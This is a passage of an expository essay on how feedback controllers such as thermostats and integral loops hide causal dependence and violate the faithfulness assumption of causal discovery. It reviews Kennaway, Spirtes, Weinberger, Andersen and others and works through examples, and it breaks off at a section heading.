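# How goal-directed feedback control hides causal dependence, and what this means for detecting agency

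## Feedback control, causal graphs and the faithfulness assumption

A feedback control system senses a quantity and acts to keep it near a target despite disturbances. Thermostats, cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals all work this way. Such systems make it hard to infer causes from statistics, because good control removes most of the statistical evidence of what the controller is doing.

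Over a winter in a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more oil on cold days than on mild ones, so fuel use follows the weather closely. The indoor temperature stays at 20 degrees and follows neither. Someone who had only the daily figures and didn't know what a furnace does would find no connection between the indoor temperature and either the oil burned or the weather. The furnace would seem to be a waste of money that the owner should switch off. The economist Milton Friedman used this comparison to discuss monetary policy. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog essay *Control and Correlation* gives a similar example, in which a careful driver holds a car at exactly 35 mph on a hilly road. The slope and the pedals determine the speed almost entirely, but the speed doesn't correlate with any of them.

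### The parts of a control loop

Four quantities describe a loop of this kind, labelled here as in Kennaway's *When causation does not imply correlation* (2013). The controlled variable, P, is what the controller senses and holds steady, here the indoor temperature. The reference, R, or set point, is the value at which the controller holds P. The output, O, is what the controller does to affect P, here the heat from the furnace. The disturbance, D, is every other influence on P, such as the weather. The error is R − P, and the gain, k, is how strongly the output responds to the error.

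In the simplest case, the output and the disturbance add up, so P = O + D. For the house, D is the temperature the rooms would settle at with the furnace off, and O is the number of degrees the furnace adds.

Proportional control makes the output a multiple of the present error, O = k(R − P), and the loop settles at an error of (R − D)/(1 + k). If the unheated house would sit at D = 5 degrees, the reference R is 20 and the gain k is 5, the house ends up 2.5 degrees too cold. Some error must remain, because with no error there would be no heat. Åström and Murray (2020), in the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, show the same shortfall in a slower-reacting process. When the reference rises by one unit, the process stops short by 0.5, 0.33 or 0.17 of a unit at gains of 1, 2 and 5. Raising the gain further doesn't solve the problem, because the process oscillates more and more and becomes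 unstable at a gain of 8.

Integral control makes the output a multiple of the error accumulated over time. The output therefore changes at a rate proportional to the current error, dO/dt = k(R − P). The heat keeps rising while the house is too cold and holds its level once the error reaches zero, so a steady output no longer requires a steady error. Åström and Murray prove that the error must be zero when the loop is at rest. If some error remained, the accumulated error would grow without limit and so would the output, which means the loop would not be at rest. The proof assumes only that the process settles. Most industrial controllers combine proportional and integral control. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, where 94.4% of the controllers did so.

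Kennaway reserves the term "control system" for systems that draw on a source of energy to keep the controlled variable at its reference. A nail can hold something still, but it isn't a control system in this sense. Kennaway also contrasts control systems with a ball in a bowl. If you push the ball with a constant force, it rolls a little way up the side and stays there until you let go. An integral controller would bring it back to the middle while you were still pushing.

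The leftover displacement doesn't quite distinguish passive stability from feedback control, because a proportional controller leaves one too. The energy source is the better criterion. A furnace burns fuel to oppose the cold, while a deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature all year without burning any. A flat temperature record alone can't be used to tell the two apart. *Homeostasis*, a physiology review, similarly describes the body's stable internal environment as the result of continuous monitoring and adjustment rather than a static balance.

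### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are in the diagram. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993), which set out much of the theory, gives the example of striking a match. The strike directly causes the flame if the diagram has only those two variables, but not if it also includes the heat of the sulphur as a variable between them.

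Their graphs contain no cycles, meaning no series of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A feedback loop breaks this rule, since the furnace warms the room and the room's temperature controls the furnace. One solution is to use a separate copy of each variable for each moment. The temperature at noon then affects the furnace a minute later, and the furnace affects the temperature a minute after that.

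An intervention sets a variable independently of its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. If you pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, the flame no longer depends on either, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. On the graph, the intervention erases the arrows into the flame and leaves the arrow from the flame to the meat. A high flame is therefore evidence that the gas is on if you merely observe it, but not if you made it with kerosene.

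*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) distinguishes hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes, from soft ones, which shift it while those causes keep acting. Knocking out a gene is a hard intervention, and partly suppressing it is a soft one. In the heated house, if you jam the furnace at full power, the room gets hot and the furnace's effect is obvious. If you only open the fuel valve a bit wider, the thermostat is still connected and cuts the burning time until the room is back at 20 degrees.

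Two assumptions connect a causal graph to data. The first, the causal Markov condition, is that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. In its full form, the condition is that once you know the values of a variable's direct causes, only the variable's own effects in the graph can give you further information about it.

A graph implies that two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked, a condition called d-separation. In the chain X → Z → Y, X and Y are dependent, but knowing Z blocks the path. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines use the example of a child who is exposed to chickenpox at her daycare centre, becomes infected and then develops a rash. Once a doctor knows that she is infected, the daycare centre is irrelevant to whether she gets the rash.

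A common effect, X → Z ← Y, behaves in the opposite way. A bulb lights if and only if its battery has charge and its switch is on. While the bulb's state is unknown, the path between charge and switch is blocked, so the two are independent. Knowing the bulb's state opens the path. If the switch is on and the bulb is dark, for example, the battery must be flat.

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that a common cause, X ← Z → Y, produces the same pattern of independences as a chain, so no independence test can tell them apart. A common effect produces a different pattern, so an algorithm can sometimes work out the direction of arrows from observational data alone.

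### Faithfulness

The Markov condition can imply that variables are independent, but never that they are dependent, so it cannot count against a graph that has too many arrows. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, points to the extreme case of a graph that connects every variable directly to every other, which implies no independences and therefore fits any data.

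Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph requires. Kennaway summarizes the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

The algorithms that Averin and colleagues survey start from that fully connected graph. They test pairs of variables and delete the line between any two that turn out to be independent, either outright or once some of the others are known. Every deletion relies on faithfulness. Given the winter's figures from the house, idealised so that the indoor temperature is unrelated to anything, the algorithms delete the lines connecting indoor temperature to fuel and to weather. Only the line between weather and fuel remains. The algorithms make the same mistake as the observer who wanted to switch off the furnace, and nothing in the figures shows the error.

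Less precise control produces a different wrong graph. Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, imagines a householder who measures the outdoor temperature every morning and sets the heating to offset it, with some random error. The outdoor temperature then affects the indoor temperature both directly and through the heating, and these effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel out (path cancellation). The indoor temperature is therefore independent of the outdoor temperature, but it still depends on the heating, because the householder's errors affect it. The only graph faithful to that pattern has arrows from the outdoor and indoor temperatures into the heating, and none into the indoor temperature. Someone who already knew that indoor temperature was the outcome could do much better, because, as Shalizi points out, an ordinary regression of it on the other two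 variables recovers the correct effects as long as control is imperfect.

Even defenders of faithfulness don't think it holds everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a methodological principle that when two variables show no dependence, we should prefer a graph that implies their independence to one that merely allows it. That seems a sensible default for systems we know nothing about. It is much less suitable for systems that engineers or evolution have built to cancel influences, which Mazaheri and colleagues regard as very common in practice.

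### Three meanings of "no dependence"

People who argue about control and causation often say that two variables "show no relationship". This can mean that their correlation is zero, that they are fully independent, or that they depend on each other too weakly to detect in the sample.

Correlation measures how well a straight line relates two variables, so it can be zero even when they are tightly connected. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, an electrical component in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage, I = C dV/dt. Someone who controls the voltage therefore also controls the current. Yet the correlation between them is exactly zero over any period in which the voltage ends where it started, because the average of V × dV/dt equals the change in V²/2 divided by the length of the period, and that change is zero. If the voltage is a sine wave, a plot of current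 against voltage is an ellipse, which clearly shows the connection. Mutual information, a statistic that measures dependence of any shape, would also detect it.

Two variables are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) construct a case in which two variables are uncorrelated but not independent. To illustrate it with coin flips, let N₁, N₂ and N₃ each be +1 or −1 at random, and compare N₁ + N₂ with N₁ − N₂ + N₃. Their correlation is zero, but knowing the first tells you something about the second. When the first is 2 or −2, N₁ and N₂ are equal and cancel in the second, which must then be 1 or −1. When the first is 0, the second can also be 3 or −3.

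Variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution are independent whenever they are uncorrelated, which is probably why so many authors use the two terms interchangeably. In general, it matters which one is used to define faithfulness. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines use independence and Kennaway uses correlation, and Kugler and colleagues show that a system can satisfy either version while violating the other.

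Independence can also come from how someone collects the data. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the capacitor's voltage wanders at random, and he samples it at intervals too long for one reading to predict the next. The plot becomes a shapeless cloud, and the mutual information disappears. Sampling faster would help, but collecting more readings at the same rate would not.

Weak dependence is a more ordinary problem, and more data does help with it. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√n for n independent observations, so it takes about 40,000 observations for a true correlation of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero. With fewer, a discovery algorithm is likely to delete a real arrow. Weak dependence is a near failure of faithfulness, and Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that near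 failures are empirically indistinguishable from exact ones without stronger assumptions.

A control loop can produce any of these. A proportional controller divides the effect of the weather by 1 + k, so at a gain of 100 a ten-degree cold snap cools the room by about a tenth of a degree, which is too little for an ordinary thermometer to detect. Under integral control, the error is proportional to the rate of change of the output, just as the capacitor's current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage, so the correlation between error and output can be zero however good the instruments are. If control were perfect, the indoor temperature would be constant and therefore statistically independent of every other variable.

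It isn't obvious what an investigator should conclude from finding no dependence between a furnace's output and a room's temperature. Does the missing dependence show that there is no causal link, or can it be a sign of a strong one? And can it reveal an agent, a system that acts to bring about a particular outcome, when that outcome is an unchanged temperature?

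## The view that exact cancellation is too rare to matter

Many researchers in causal discovery would answer that if two variables show no dependence, then almost always neither causes the other. They accept that a cause's effects can cancel out, but this requires such a precise match that it should hardly ever happen by chance.

A lot of research relies on this step. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) imagines a population in which anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If the data leave out no common cause, a researcher can conclude that anxiety and weight both affect blood pressure. If blood pressure affected them instead, we would expect anxiety and weight to be correlated. Without faithfulness, the missing correlation would not be evidence about what causes what, and the conclusion wouldn't follow.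 Papineau thinks that anyone who rejects such reasoning entirely must also dismiss a large body of respected work in several disciplines.

### How two paths cancel

The standard example of path cancellation comes from a 1976 paper by Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly. They also lower the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which raises it. If these two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as women who don't, even though the pill affects their risk in two ways.

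In a linear version, let X stand for the pill, M for pregnancy and Y for thrombosis, all measured on continuous scales:

M = bX + noise

Y = aX + cM + noise

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the total effect of X on Y is a + bc, which is zero only if a = −bc. If b = −0.5, c = 0.6 and a = 0.3, the pill raises the risk by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.3 through pregnancy, so X and Y are uncorrelated. If a is 0.4 instead, and X and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the correlation is about 0.085. That is two standard errors from zero in a sample of about 550, so a modest study would probably detect it.

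### The measure-zero argument

Each choice of a, b and c is a point in three-dimensional space. The points where a = −bc form a curved surface, which has no volume. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models with any number of variables, the parameter values that violate faithfulness also have a total volume of zero, or "measure zero". Christopher Meek later proved the same for discrete variables.

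A set with zero volume can still have nonzero probability. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares the problem to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board with an infinitely thin line on it. The line has no area, so the probability of hitting it is zero if the throws spread smoothly over the board. But if the player can aim at the line and never misses, the probability is one.

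The argument therefore needs an assumption about how the parameters get their values. Weinberger cites the philosopher Daniel Steel's sufficient condition that each parameter varies continuously, both on its own and once you know any of the others. For the pill, this means that knowing b and c still leaves a continuous range of possible values for a. That is reasonable if the pill's direct effect on clotting is unrelated to how dangerous pregnancy is, but false if some process sets a equal to −bc.

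Papineau gives a deeper reason to expect dependence. In his theory, X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose noise terms (the unmeasured influences on each variable) are independent of one another. Causally linked variables share some of these influences, so they normally vary together, and only a special combination of coefficients can prevent this. Papineau calls exact cancellation an "unlucky freak", but he doesn't think the nature of causation rules it out. His theory doesn't require the coefficients to be independent of one another, so it allows for systems in which something has tuned one coefficient to offset another.

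### Failures that the data can reveal

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), accept that assuming a smooth distribution over the parameters can be unreasonable, and they mention thermostats as a case where failures of faithfulness may be common. They therefore ask which failures a researcher could detect from the data. A failure is undetectable if some false acyclic graph is faithful to the observed independences, and detectable otherwise.

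One of their detectable cases has two fair coins and a bell. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. If you know how only one coin landed, the probability of ringing is still 0.5, so the bell is independent of each coin. Every pair of variables is independent, so a faithful graph would have no arrows. But a graph with no arrows implies that the bell is also independent of the two coins taken together, and it isn't. Faithfulness therefore fails without any cancelling paths, and the failure can be detected from the data.

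The cancellation in the pill example is undetectable. The pill and thrombosis are independent, both are dependent on pregnancy, and they become dependent on each other once you know whether a woman is pregnant. Two independent causes of a common effect produce the same pattern, so a discovery algorithm would return a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy.

The failure is undetectable here because the three variables are all directly connected to each other, forming a triangle. If researchers also measure something between pregnancy and thrombosis, such as the speed of blood flow, the triangle disappears and the failure becomes detectable. Zhang and Spirtes prove that every undetectable failure involves a triangle in which effects cancel, provided that the Markov condition holds and the true graph has no superfluous arrows. This makes faithfulness much easier to defend, because its supporters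 can accept that it fails in many ways and need only argue that this kind of failure is rare.

Zhang and Spirtes class the thermostat as a detectable failure of faithfulness. Their graph has separate variables for the furnace and the temperature at each moment. Running the furnace at noon warms the room shortly afterwards, but by evening the thermostat has compensated, and the temperature no longer depends on what the furnace did at noon. The graph doesn't require this independence, so faithfulness fails. The failure is detectable because it involves variables that are far apart in the graph, rather than two corners of a triangle.

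This classification holds only if someone measures the room often enough to see it warm up before the thermostat compensates. With only the daily figures for the heated house, the failure is undetectable, because a false graph fits them perfectly. The failure in Shalizi's example is undetectable too, because outdoor temperature, heating and indoor temperature form a triangle. Even when a failure is detectable, the researcher learns only that something is wrong, not necessarily which graph is true.

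### Cancellation on purpose

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover object that policymakers often try to make effects cancel. Steel discusses a city that improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster. This would increase traffic deaths, but the city hires just enough police to prevent the increase, so better roads have no overall effect on deaths.

Steel replies that trying isn't enough. Cancellation is assured if a process pushes the effects towards the values at which they cancel (selection) and no other influences scatter them around those values (homogeneity). Hiring police provides selection, but homogeneity is much harder to achieve because drivers' habits, the weather and the quality of policing all vary in ways that the city can't plan for. Steel argues that the populations studied in causal discovery typically lack homogeneity. But Weinberger points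 out that a little scatter still leaves the effects close to cancelling, and whether that is close enough to mislead a researcher varies from case to case.

Feedback makes Steel's reply less convincing. A city that keeps counting deaths, and keeps hiring until they return to their old level, doesn't need to predict how drivers will behave. Weinberger considers this trial-and-error version and agrees that it makes the road improvements independent of later deaths. He sets it aside because the independence comes from repeated adjustment over time, not from cancellation in a triangle. But this version most resembles a thermostat, and anyone without records of the intermediate adjustments couldn't detect the failure.

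Weinberger begins his own defence by asking what it means to assign a probability to a parameter, given that a parameter has a single fixed value in any one population. He answers that a parameter depends on a variable in some larger model. For example, the effect of better roads on speeding depends on the number of police, so different values of that parameter correspond to different numbers of police.

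If someone coordinates two parameters, the variables behind them are correlated, and by the Markov condition the correlation needs a causal explanation. One variable may affect the other, they may have a common cause, or the sample may include only cases selected for a common effect. In the city, whatever makes speeding deadly affects both the number of deaths and the decision about how many police to hire. Researchers are already supposed to include common causes in their models, and once they include this one, along with the possibility that the city does nothing, better roads and deaths are dependent again.

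Andersen raised balanced effects in evolved organisms as a counterexample. Weinberger attributes the balance to selection, since researchers only observe the organisms that survived. On this account, coordinated parameters are a sign that the model has left out a variable or that the sample is biased.

This diagnosis is good, but acting on it isn't always practical. For the heated house, a researcher could record whether the thermostat works and include some houses where it doesn't. A physiologist can't do the same with animals that died out long ago. Weinberger's argument requires only that the effects could have failed to cancel, not that anyone has observed such a failure. He also grants that faithfulness fails in the original population.

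Weinberger does not claim that uncoordinated cancellations are rare, either. A coincidence can be likely. For example, two independent coins that each land heads 90% of the time will both land heads 81% of the time. He instead defends faithfulness as a way of choosing between models. A faithful graph predicts an independence from its structure alone, while an unfaithful one also needs its parameters to match for no reason. This is a fair objection when nothing explains the match, but a controller would explain it.

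### Near cancellation

Effects can also nearly cancel. If the pill's direct effect is 0.31 rather than 0.3, its correlation with thrombosis is below 0.009, which only a very large sample could reveal. The coefficient values that produce near-cancellation occupy a positive volume of the parameter space. If a, b and c are each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the total effect is within 0.1 of zero almost 10% of the time, although the probability that it is exactly zero is 0. Papineau dismisses exact cancellation for practical purposes but regards approximate cancellation as a real danger for researchers.

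Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how quickly the problem grows with more variables. They counted a system as a near failure if any correlation, with or without other variables held fixed, had a magnitude no larger than a threshold λ when faithfulness required it to be nonzero. They generated random graphs of ten variables, with effects drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Even when each variable had only two neighbours on average, about 70% of the systems were near failures at λ = 0.001, about 90% at 0.01 and nearly all at 0.1. A correlation of 0.001 is about one standard error from zero in a sample of a million.

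Many of these near failures come from weak arrows rather than cancellation. A tree has only one path between any two variables, so no paths can cancel, but some arrows may be very weak. Uhler and colleagues prove that in a tree with p variables, at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) of the parameter space is close to a violation. For 100 variables and λ = 0.01, that is at least 63%.

To see how much weak effects mattered, they repeated the simulations with every effect at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. Near failures became much less common in trees, but stayed about as common in a type of graph with many paths between the same variables, because strong effects can cancel each other too.

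Defenders of causal discovery can fairly reply that missing a very weak arrow is often a small mistake. The percentages also depend on the uniform distribution, and Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that they would be lower if strong effects were more common and higher if weak ones were. Some methods don't test for independence. Penalized maximum likelihood, for example, scores how well whole graphs fit the data, though it needs its own assumption about the size of effects. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) still presents the measure-zero argument alongside Uhler and colleagues' objection.

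More data can't fully solve the problem for algorithms that rely on independence tests. Zhang and Spirtes explain that, whatever the sample size, some faithful systems are so close to violating faithfulness that the standard algorithm is likely to get them wrong. The algorithm finds the right answer with enough observations, but nobody can say in advance how many it will need.

### Weaker substitutes for faithfulness

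Another response is to assume less. Zhang and Spirtes describe Conservative PC, a cautious version of the standard algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has connected X to M and M to Y, but not X to Y. It then looks at the sets of other variables that make X and Y independent when conditioned on. If faithfulness holds, M belongs to all of these sets or to none. If M belongs to only some, Conservative PC leaves the direction of the arrows undecided. In simulations by Joseph Ramsey, it was almost as fast as the standard algorithm and significantly more accurate on moderate samples, even for faithful systems. Zhang and Spirtes attribute the greater accuracy to its caution about near failures of faithfulness.

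Marx, Gretton and Mooij, in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2021), relax the assumption about which variables are connected. Faithfulness requires two directly connected variables to be dependent whatever else you know. Marx and colleagues allow them to appear independent, as long as they show dependence in combination with a third variable. This condition allows for the bell and the coins. Data on those three variables can't show which one is the effect, but adding a fourth variable that also influences the bell can. The condition can also cover some cancellations among four variables, but not cancellation in a triangle.

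Other substitutes favour simple graphs. Frugality, for example, means choosing a graph with as few arrows as the Markov condition allows. In the pill example, this selects the wrong graph, because the true one has three arrows and the false one has two. A weaker condition requires only that removing any arrow would violate the Markov condition. Both graphs meet this condition, so it can't distinguish them.

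Kugler and colleagues complain that the field has no principled way to choose between such assumptions other than "mathematical beauty". Knowledge of the system would be a better guide. If a researcher knows that something is adjusting one effect to offset another, the rarity of accidental cancellation is no reason to assume faithfulness.

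## The view that control breaks faithfulness by design

Kennaway argues that a control system violates faithfulness because it works. Its function is to stop disturbances from affecting the controlled variable, and the better it does this, the less dependence remains for a discovery algorithm to find. He concludes that methods that require faithfulness cannot be applied to such systems.

Feedback differs from the cancellation in Shalizi's example, where the householder reads the outdoor temperature and calculates how much heat will offset it. That method leaves any unmeasured disturbance unopposed. A thermostat has no outdoor sensor and responds only to the error, so it also compensates for an open window or a room full of guests. In the true graph, the disturbance therefore affects the output only through the controlled variable.

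### An integral controller worked through

Kennaway's simplest example is an integral controller with its reference fixed at zero:

dO/dt = k(R − P) = −kP

P = O + D

Rearranging the first equation gives P = −(1/k) dO/dt, so the controlled variable is proportional to the rate of change of the output. A variable that stays within bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change in the long run, as explained below. O and P are therefore uncorrelated, although each directly affects the other.

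The other two correlations follow from D = P − O. The covariance of P with D is the variance of P minus the covariance of P with O. Since P and O are uncorrelated, this is just the variance of P, and dividing it by the standard deviations of P and D gives a correlation of σ_P/σ_D. The variance of D is also the sum of the variances of P and O, which determines the correlation between O and D.

Kennaway simulated this loop for 1,000 seconds with k = 100. The disturbance varied smoothly and randomly, and its value at one moment did not predict its value a second later. The loop settles in about a hundredth of a second, fast enough to keep up with these changes. The disturbance rejection ratio, which is the standard deviation of the disturbance divided by that of the error, was 23.2. The correlation between P and D should therefore be 1/23.2, or 0.043.

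| Pair | Direct causal link | Predicted correlation | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0 | 0.002 |
| P and D | Yes, from D to P | σ_P/σ_D = 0.043 | 0.043 |
| O and D | None | −√(1 − σ_P²/σ_D²) = −0.999 | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct link, just as fuel use follows the weather in Friedman's house.

O and P are uncorrelated at any positive gain, so this result doesn't depend on tuning a parameter. In the birth control example, by contrast, the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated only if a = −bc. The correlation between P and D does depend on the gain, and it weakens as control improves. When the controller keeps up, O is close to −D, so P is close to (1/k) dD/dt. The small remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to how fast the weather is changing, and doubling the gain roughly halves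 it. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, similarly show that tuning an integral controller changes how the loop fluctuates but not where it settles.

The correlation between O and P is exactly zero only if the controller is purely integral. With proportional control and a constant reference, O = −kP, so the correlation is −1. If a controller combines integral and proportional control, with a proportional gain of k_p, the correlation is −k_p × σ_P/σ_O. For a proportional gain of 5 and an output that varies 23 times as much as the controlled variable, that is −0.22. Most industrial controllers combine the two, so exact zeros are probably less common than Kennaway's examples suggest. But all good controllers keep the variation in P small, so ordinary sensor noise can hide the remaining correlation.

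### Why a bounded variable is uncorrelated with its rate of change

The sea at a harbour wall rises and falls through the same heights. Averaged over many tides, its rate of change at any given height is therefore zero, and the height doesn't indicate whether the water is rising or falling. A variable that grows exponentially is an exception because it never comes back down.

Kennaway proves that the correlation is zero over an infinite period, as long as the averages and the correlation exist. Over a finite period, a small correlation remains if the bounded variable doesn't end where it started, but this correlation approaches zero as the period gets longer.

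The capacitor has only one causal route, from the voltage to the current, so no other route can cancel it. If we define faithfulness in terms of correlation, as Kennaway does, it can fail without path cancellation and even without feedback.

Slow sampling makes the causal dependence even harder to detect. In an earlier blog post, *Causality does not imply correlation*, Kennaway published two records of a capacitor with a randomly wandering voltage, one sampled 1,000 times as often as the other. In the fast record, the difference between two successive voltages, divided by the time between them, is almost exactly proportional to the current, and anyone who plots the data has a good chance of noticing this. In the slow record, the voltage wanders so far between readings that one can infer very little from the difference about the current at either moment.

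Even the fast record doesn't show which variable is the cause. Some power supplies fix the current instead of the voltage. The current then causes the voltage, but the equation relating them is the same.

Kennaway complains that some discovery methods require researchers to discard the useful part of the data. A 2008 method by Gustavo Lacerda, Peter Spirtes and colleagues allows causal graphs with cycles, but it recommends sampling too slowly to catch any transient effects. In the capacitor, only the transient effects reveal the relationship. The method also assumes that when a variable's next value is written as a weighted sum of present values, the weight on its own present value is less than 1. An integral controller violates this assumption because its next output is its present output plus a correction, which makes that weight exactly 1.

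### Measuring the disturbance

Someone who could record everything that affects the room could easily detect the hidden dependence. Since P = O + D, the correlation between P and D is exactly 1 when O is held fixed. Shalizi's regression works because, on days when the furnace gives the same amount of heat, any difference in the indoor temperature must come from the disturbance.

But D stands for every influence on P other than the output, including those nobody has thought of. Kennaway therefore splits it into a measured part, D₀, and an independent unmeasured part, D₁, which accounts for a tenth of the variance. If all of D were measured, O + D would have a correlation of 1 with P, because P equals O + D. In the simulation, the correlation between O + D₀ and P is only 0.132.

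The reason is that O + D₀ equals P − D₁, and D₁ varies about seven times as much as P (the standard deviations are 0.318 and 0.046). D₁, the unmeasured part of the disturbance, is small only compared with the whole disturbance. Conditioning on O doesn't help much either, since the correlation between P and D₀ with O held fixed is about 0.14, calculated from Kennaway's figures.

A correlation of 0.13 is still detectable, since about 240 independent observations would put it two standard errors from zero. If the controller were ten times better, the correlation would fall to about 0.013, and detecting it would take roughly 24,000 observations. A researcher who wants to recover the link this way must measure the disturbance more completely as control improves.

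### Moving references and fast disturbances

If the reference also varies at random, the controlled variable follows it almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 in Kennaway's simulation. The output must then be close to R − D, and its correlations with R, P and D are all about 0.7 in size. The output's correlation with the error is −0.002, although the error is the only variable that directly affects the output.

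To detect failures of faithfulness, Zhang and Spirtes rely on a weaker assumption, that effects don't cancel within a triangle. This example violates that assumption too. The error, the output and the controlled variable form a triangle. The assumption covers only graphs without cycles, but Kennaway applies it anyway and finds that six of the twelve correlations it requires to be nonzero are zero. He says that in each of his examples the data are faithful to some graph, but not to the true one.

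In another variant, the controller is proportional and the environment does the integrating, as when a heater gradually warms a tank of water. A constant disturbance then leaves an error equal in size to the disturbance divided by the gain. At high gain, an investigator could easily measure the output but might find no error and conclude that the error plays no role in producing it.

Kennaway also tried disturbances that were too fast for the controller to counter. He set the gain to 1, so the loop took about a second to settle, and used disturbances that changed completely within a tenth of a second. These disturbances reached the controlled variable almost unopposed. The output was still the integral of the error, so it still had zero correlation with P, and in some versions it correlated with no other variable.

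The fast case matters because defenders of faithfulness sometimes attribute its failures to equilibrium. In 2010, Mark Voortman, Denver Dash and Marek Druzdzel published a discovery method for dynamical systems and acknowledged that equilibrium violates the method's faithfulness assumption. Kennaway replies that the assumption also fails for the capacitor and the overwhelmed controller, which are not at equilibrium.

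### Andersen on evolved systems

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology, with three arguments.

Members of a set with measure zero can still turn up often. The rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, so a number picked at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational. Yet most of the numbers we use are rational, because we don't pick them at random. Biologists don't pick systems at random either. They study organisms that have survived, often because their internal mechanisms are in balance.

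Andersen next argues that natural selection makes balanced systems common. Even if every combination of parameters had once been equally likely, organisms with badly matched mechanisms would have died and those with well-matched ones would have left more offspring. The main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides and seasons. These slugs can seal off their mantle (the body's outer covering), and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together regulate sodium and potassium. According to Andersen, this makes internal salinity independent of external salinity over the whole range the slugs normally encounter.

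The slugs are weaker evidence than they first appear. Sealing the mantle blocks the effect of the seawater rather than offsetting it, and an independence that comes from a blocked route doesn't threaten faithfulness. The pumps may keep the two ions in balance with each other, but they don't keep the concentrations constant. Andersen quotes a physiological study by Berger and Kharazova which reports that the concentrations of both ions drop at low salinity and increase at high salinity, so they do depend on salinity.

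Zhang and Spirtes showed that failures of faithfulness outside triangles are the ones that researchers can detect, provided that they measure the variables in between. Andersen gets this result backwards, and concludes that their methods couldn't detect the failure in the two pumps because the graph isn't a triangle.

The remaining argument, and the most useful in practice, is that data can violate faithfulness even if the system doesn't. Two effects may differ by less than the measurement error. A process may return to equilibrium in 50 milliseconds while the instrument takes a reading every 500. Or a variable may oscillate around its target at the same rate as the researcher takes readings, so every reading falls at the same point in the cycle. A well-chosen experiment would expose any of these problems, but to choose it the researcher would need to know the causal graph, which is what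 they are trying to find.

Andersen and Kennaway explain the missing dependence differently. Andersen argues that selection pushes parameters towards the values at which effects balance, so Steel's objection about scatter still partly applies. Kennaway's loop does not depend on special parameter values. An organism that uses integral feedback only needs to inherit the mechanism, and a mutation that doubled its gain would leave the output and the controlled variable just as uncorrelated as before.

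### Weak dependence without a controller

*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes a way for dependence to weaken with no controller involved. In a nonlinear system, one variable's effect on another can change with the state of the whole system, and even change sign. Suppose that Y at the next moment depends on X now and on a hidden state S. A researcher who doesn't observe S sees only the average relationship:

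P(Y_{t+1} | X_t) = ∫ P(Y_{t+1} | X_t, S_t = s) dμ(s)

Here μ describes how much time the system spends in each state over the long run. If X raises Y in some states and lowers it in others, the effects can largely cancel in the average. The paper calls the result "effective independence", meaning a dependence too weak to detect in a realistic sample. This cancellation can't happen in a static linear system such as Y = aX + noise, where X has the same effect, a, in every state.

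The paper illustrates this with predators and prey. Predators suppress the prey's growth while its population is collapsing, and a decline in predators then lets the prey recover. The example doesn't quite work, because on this description predators reduce the prey's growth in both phases. A simpler example does show the effect. Let S be +1 or −1, let X vary around zero independently of S, and let Y = SX. If S spends half the time at each value, X and Y are uncorrelated.

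The paper claims that this mechanism, unlike path cancellation, needs no fine tuning, which seems too strong. If S is +1 for 60% of the time instead of 50%, the correlation is 0.2, and a hundred observations would be enough to notice it. Zero correlation still requires a balance, now between the times spent in different states instead of between parameters, and the paper offers no evidence of how often real systems come close to it. X and Y also always have the same size in this case, so a test for general dependence would normally find the link even when the correlation is zero. The paper's appendix proves a theorem about "mixing" systems, in which the influence of the past gradually fades, but the theorem shows only that dependence disappears at very long time lags, not that the dependence of Y_{t+1} on X_t is weak.

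Still, the mechanism is real, so a missing dependence is not by itself a sign of control. The predators and prey have no reference value, and nothing in the system acts to keep the prey's growth unrelated to the number of predators.

### Would better data or methods find the link?

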